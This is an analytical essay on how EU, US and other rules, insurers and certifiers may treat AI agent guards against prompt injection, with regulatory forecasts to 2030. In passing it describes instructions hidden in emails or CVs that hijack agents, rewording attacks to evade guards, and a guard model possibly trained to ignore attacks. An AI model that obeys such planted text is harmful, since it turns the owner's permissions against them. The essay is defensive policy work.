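The Cyber Resilience Act covers products sold in the EU, even if the seller is based elsewhere. According to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Resilience Act Commission clarifies important and critical product categories*, it binds manufacturers and, in some cases, importers and distributors. Manufacturers can assess ordinary products themselves, and can often do the same for class I products, such as antivirus software. Class II products always need outside assessment or certification.

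*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) describes each category. A product belongs to a category only if its "core functionality" fits the description, so a router with a built-in firewall is still classified as a router.

The antivirus category covers software that finds or removes "malicious software or code" on devices. The examples are viruses, worms, ransomware, spyware and trojans. A prompt filter fits this description badly because a hidden instruction in an email is ordinary text. Treating that text as code once an agent obeys it would stretch the definition. A scanner that checks an agent's plugins for malware fits much better.

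Firewalls and intrusion prevention systems are both in class II. Firewalls protect a network or system from unauthorised access by monitoring and restricting traffic. The category includes anti-spam gateways, which also check the content of messages, so a guard that filters traffic between an agent and its tools could easily qualify. Intrusion prevention systems respond to intrusions and can run on a single computer. But a vendor could argue that a hijacked agent involves neither unauthorised access nor an intrusion, because the agent uses permissions its owner gave it.

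| Type of guard | Closest category | Who assesses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scanner for malicious plugins and tools | Antivirus, class I | The vendor, if it follows recognised standards |
| Gateway for tool connections | Firewall, class II | An outside body |
| Endpoint component that blocks actions | Possibly intrusion prevention, class II | An outside body, if it fits |
| System that gives agents identities and permissions | Identity management, class I | The vendor, if it follows recognised standards |
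| Library that checks text inside the agent | Probably none | The vendor |

These classifications follow from the wording, which a regulator could read differently. The regulation mentions AI agents only once, when it counts browsers with built-in agents as browsers. A vendor that prefers to assess its own product has a reason to say the product isn't a firewall, though that will be hard to argue if its website advertises an "AI firewall".

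It is also hard to tell how the Cyber Resilience Act applies to guards that run on the vendor's servers. The Act covers remote processing if a product can't perform one of its functions without it. If a guard has software on the customer's computer and a classifier in the cloud, both parts would therefore be covered. An online service with nothing to install probably would not be. The European Commission announced non-binding advice on remote processing in July 2026, in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

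### What changes by December 2027

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to report severe security incidents, according to the European Union. These can include an attacker putting malicious code into a product. If the May compromise of Guardrails AI had happened four months later, the company would probably have had to send a first warning within 24 hours, assuming the Act covered its product.

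The Cyber Resilience Act's main requirements apply from 11 December 2027, and most of the standards that would help vendors meet them are unfinished. The first, on general principles, came out on 18 November 2026 (European Commission, *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*). The European standards body ETSI began the approval process for 17 more in August (Poireault, 2026, *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*). The European Union expects further standards on 30 October 2027, six weeks before the deadline. A class I vendor whose standard is late may have to find an outside assessor at the same time as many other vendors.

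Two of ETSI's drafts matter most for guards, and neither covers how well a product detects attacks. The antivirus draft, *Cybersecurity requirements for software that searches for, removes, or quarantines malicious software* (2026), addresses detection only where it affects the product's own security, for example when detection requires high privileges. *Cybersecurity requirements for firewalls, intrusion detection and/or prevention systems* (2026) excludes "detection accuracy rates" and "false positive thresholds" from its scope.

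The firewall draft covers the safety of the code that parses traffic and defines what counts as failing open. Ormandy found many of the worst antivirus flaws in parsing code. Parsing flaws and failing open are risks for agent guards too, so the Act could make guards safer to install.

It is unclear which flaws in a guard count as known exploitable vulnerabilities under the Act. If every wording that gets past a guard counted, the Act would bar almost every guard from sale. ETSI's exclusion of detection accuracy suggests that missed attacks do not count, but a bug that lets an attacker switch the guard off almost certainly does.

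### The AI Act and the hidden line in a CV

The EU's AI Act puts stricter duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that screen job applicants. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses in the system. This seems to cover an applicant who hides an instruction in a CV.

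The duty falls on the system's provider, usually the company that develops it and sells it under its own name. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions, but the Act sets no minimum. The Act also doesn't require a separate guard, so a provider could instead limit what the system can do or use a model that resists injection better.

A company that supplies a guard for a high-risk system has a lesser duty under Article 25. It must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. This could make guard vendors give some customers test results that they don't publish. Suppliers of most free, open-source components are exempt. The company using the system must follow the system's instructions, monitor it and keep logs.

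Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must protect the models and the infrastructure they run on. This requirement mainly protects against attacks on the developer, such as theft of the model, and does little for a customer whose agent reads a malicious email.

The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. An assistant that only summarises office mail is unlikely to fall into either group.

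### Government advice that may harden into rules

On 1 May 2026 six cyber agencies from Australia, the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand published joint advice on AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends that companies use agents only for low-risk tasks, and several of its recommendations describe what guards do:

- Filter inputs for prompt injection, and check tools' responses for malicious instructions.
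- Layer several kinds of guardrail, from simple rules to machine learning, rather than rely on one.
- Monitor agents while they run, and pause them when they behave unusually.
- Have an agent stop and ask a person when it is uncertain.
- Require a person's approval for high-impact actions.

Companies can follow this advice with their own software or their platform owner's guards. The agencies also recommend checking that outside components come from trusted sources and keeping a register of them, which applies to guards as well.

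The American standards agency NIST began its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes its aims as supporting industry standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. By early April, NIST had asked for comments on securing agents and on a concept paper about agent identity, according to Pillsbury. The initiative is at an early stage, and nothing in it requires a company to buy a guard.

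Advice can become binding when someone writes it into a contract or a government policy. The US Defense Department, for instance, requires many contractors to follow a NIST standard for protecting sensitive information. In *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS*, Forrester compares the joint advice to Australia's Essential Eight, a list of basic security measures, and expects organisations beyond its main audience to adopt the advice. The Australian government eventually made the Essential Eight compulsory for many of its own departments. Forrester sells advice on AI security, so it gains if companies take the guidance seriously, but the Essential Eight is a good precedent.

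### "Blocks 99% of attacks"

US law already lets the FTC act against a vendor that exaggerates. A company must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, and the FTC doesn't have to prove intent to deceive. A vendor could therefore break the law by claiming a detection rate that it sincerely believes but has no good evidence for.

The FTC has used this power against several sellers of AI products:

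- Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. In 2025 the FTC alleged that an independent test had found 53% accuracy on general text, and that the underlying model had been built to classify academic writing. The order required Workado to have reliable evidence for such claims and to notify customers.
- Evolv sold AI weapons scanners to schools. The FTC alleged in 2024 that Evolv had exaggerated how well they found weapons and ignored harmless items. Evolv had to let some schools cancel their contracts.
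- IntelliVision said that photos and videos couldn't fool its facial recognition software. The FTC alleged in 2024 that the company lacked adequate evidence, and the order required competent testing behind future claims.

All three companies settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. But the disputed claims are close to what guard vendors advertise. Workado's detector resembles PIGuard, which did well on texts like its training data and badly on others. The Evolv case covered false alarms as well as detection, and IntelliVision's claim was about people trying to fool the product.

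Suppose a vendor tests its guard on 1,000 published attacks, blocks 990 and advertises that it "blocks 99% of attacks". The figure is correct for that test, but a reasonable buyer may think it applies to the attacks their company will face. If the guard blocks only 60% when testers reword the attacks, the claim is probably deceptive. The claim would also be misleading if the model, rather than the guard, had stopped 800 of the 990.

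A claim that a guard stops 99% of attacks is hard to defend because nobody has a random sample of the attacks that companies face. The sample size is easier to achieve. If a guard stops all of 299 randomly chosen attacks, we can say with 95% confidence that it stops at least 99% of attacks of that kind. It would be much easier to defend "Blocked 990 of 1,000 attacks in this test", with a link to the test and the false positive rate.

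A 2024 settlement in Texas went further. Pieces Technologies, which sells AI software to hospitals, had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed that when it advertised such figures, it would either explain what they meant and how it had calculated them or have an outside auditor check them.

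Still, these orders came after the sales, and each bound only one company. The law also does nothing about a vendor that promises only "advanced protection". If regulators punish specific claims, some vendors may stop publishing numbers, which would leave buyers with even less information.

### Insurers, certificates and questionnaires

Private contracts could make guards common before any law does. Cyber insurers have done this with other controls. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, many began to require multi-factor authentication, in which users must prove their identity with more than a password.

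Insurers can enforce such conditions. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a US court to cancel a policy held by International Control Services, which had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers said the company had claimed to protect its servers with multi-factor authentication but had used it only on its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. A company that wrongly states that all its agents run behind a guard could also lose its cover.

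Insurers had plenty of ransomware claims to learn from, but they have few recorded losses from prompt injection. With so little data, they can't easily tell how much a guard reduces the risk, so they may exclude AI losses. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

Certification is also developing. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages AI, so a certified company could still have a weak guard. In 2025, the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched AIUC-1, a standard specifically for agents that includes outside testing against attacks. The start-up also arranges insurance for agents, so it has a reason to want accurate tests, since poor ones could lead to claims. But it also wants customers to pass.

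Purchasing questionnaires will probably spread fastest because any large customer can add a question such as "Do you check your agents' inputs for prompt injection?" As with the payment card rules for antivirus software, a supplier could truthfully answer yes even with a weak product, so many suppliers will use the filter that comes with their platform.

Guards are therefore likely to become compulsory for many companies, though less uniformly than antivirus software did. The card networks could impose one standard on every shop that took cards, but no organisation has that power over companies that use agents. A good requirement would also accept alternatives to guards. An agent that can only read a public website may not need a guard, and a company may improve safety more by removing an agent's access to email than by filtering what the agent reads.

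### Whether the law should set a minimum

The best argument for a legal minimum, which also supports the payment card rules, is that the people harmed often didn't choose the product. If a hospital's agent leaks patient records, the patients bear much of the loss, so the hospital may spend too little on protection. A minimum would also remove products that barely work, such as a detector that catches less than 1% of planted instructions.

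Governments already set minimum standards for some security equipment. US law requires the government to certify explosive detectors before it deploys them at airports. The tests use the types and amounts of explosive that attackers are likely to choose, and the government keeps the exact requirements secret, which makes it harder to tune a machine to the test.

Airport detectors have two advantages over agent guards. The chemistry of explosives changes slowly, and a government agency controls how airports use the machines. Even so, a good machine doesn't guarantee a secure checkpoint. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers got banned items past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

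Attacks on agents change much faster than rules. The European Commission asked for the Cyber Resilience Act's standards in February 2025, and ETSI's drafts on antivirus software and firewalls are dated July 2026. In those 17 months, developers released many new models, any of which could have made test attacks useless. A public test would also soon become training data, and a secret one would have to stay secret while dozens of vendors took it repeatedly.

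The measurements are still poor. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that the results of existing evaluations can change with small differences in wording, and that such gaps can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". Even a perfectly realistic test would need many attacks to measure a guard accurately. If the law required a guard to stop at least 95 of 100 attacks, a guard that stops 94% on average would pass about 44% of the time, and one that stops 96% would fail about 21% of the time.

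A general minimum would do more harm than good for now. It would give weak evidence legal force, and vendors could point to a pass as proof of safety. A duty to explain advertised figures, like the one Pieces accepted, would be more useful because it works for any kind of guard and wouldn't become outdated when a new model comes out. Governments could also set minimums for the guards they buy, since they can choose test attacks that suit their own agents and change them as often as they like.

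### Rules by the end of 2030

The first forecast covers public authorities' lawsuits, settlements and orders, but not private lawsuits. The second covers the payment card standard, the US government's FedRAMP scheme for approving cloud services, and the ten largest American cyber insurers.

| Forecast for 31 December 2030 | Probability (own judgement) | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
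| The FTC or a US state has acted against a vendor over false or unsupported claims about how well its agent guard works | 45% | By the end of 2028 neither has opened a publicly known investigation of any guard vendor's claims |
| At least one of these bodies makes approval or cover for some companies conditional on checking agents' inputs or actions as they run | 75% | By the end of 2028 insurers mostly exclude losses from agents and neither scheme has proposed such a rule |
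| An EU law, official EU guidance or a European standard names agent guards as an example of an "important" product under the Cyber Resilience Act | 55% | The Commission says that most guards are ordinary products |
| US federal, EU or UK law sets a minimum detection rate for guards sold to private companies | 3% | No legislature has held a vote on such a minimum by the end of 2029 |
| A G7 government has issued a new order that bars its agencies from using some foreign vendors' agent guards | 75% | By the end of 2028 none has proposed restrictions that would cover guards |

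The forecast probability of FTC action is below 50% because guard vendors mostly sell to companies, which can test products and sue for themselves. The FTC also won its main antivirus cases over fake scans and misused data, where it didn't have to measure how well a product detected malware. A large breach at a company whose vendor had promised 99% protection would make FTC action much more likely.

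A requirement to check agents at runtime is likely, because official advice already recommends it and an auditor can easily confirm that a guard is switched on. A requirement to buy the guard from a company other than the agent's developer is much less likely, perhaps 7%, because it would exclude the filters many companies already have and platform owners would oppose it.

For the last forecast, an order counts even if it covers guards only as part of a wider category, such as all AI products from certain countries. Governments that worried about Kaspersky's access to files have at least as much reason to worry about a guard that reads an agent's mail and can block its actions. A ban on sales to private customers is less likely, at around 15%, because most well-known commercial guards come from the US and countries friendly to it.

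Restrictions will be harder to justify for guards that run entirely on the customer's own machines. Anyone can download Qwen3Guard, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and run it without sending any text back to Alibaba. A government might still fear that the model had been trained to ignore certain attacks, which would be very hard for a buyer to rule out.
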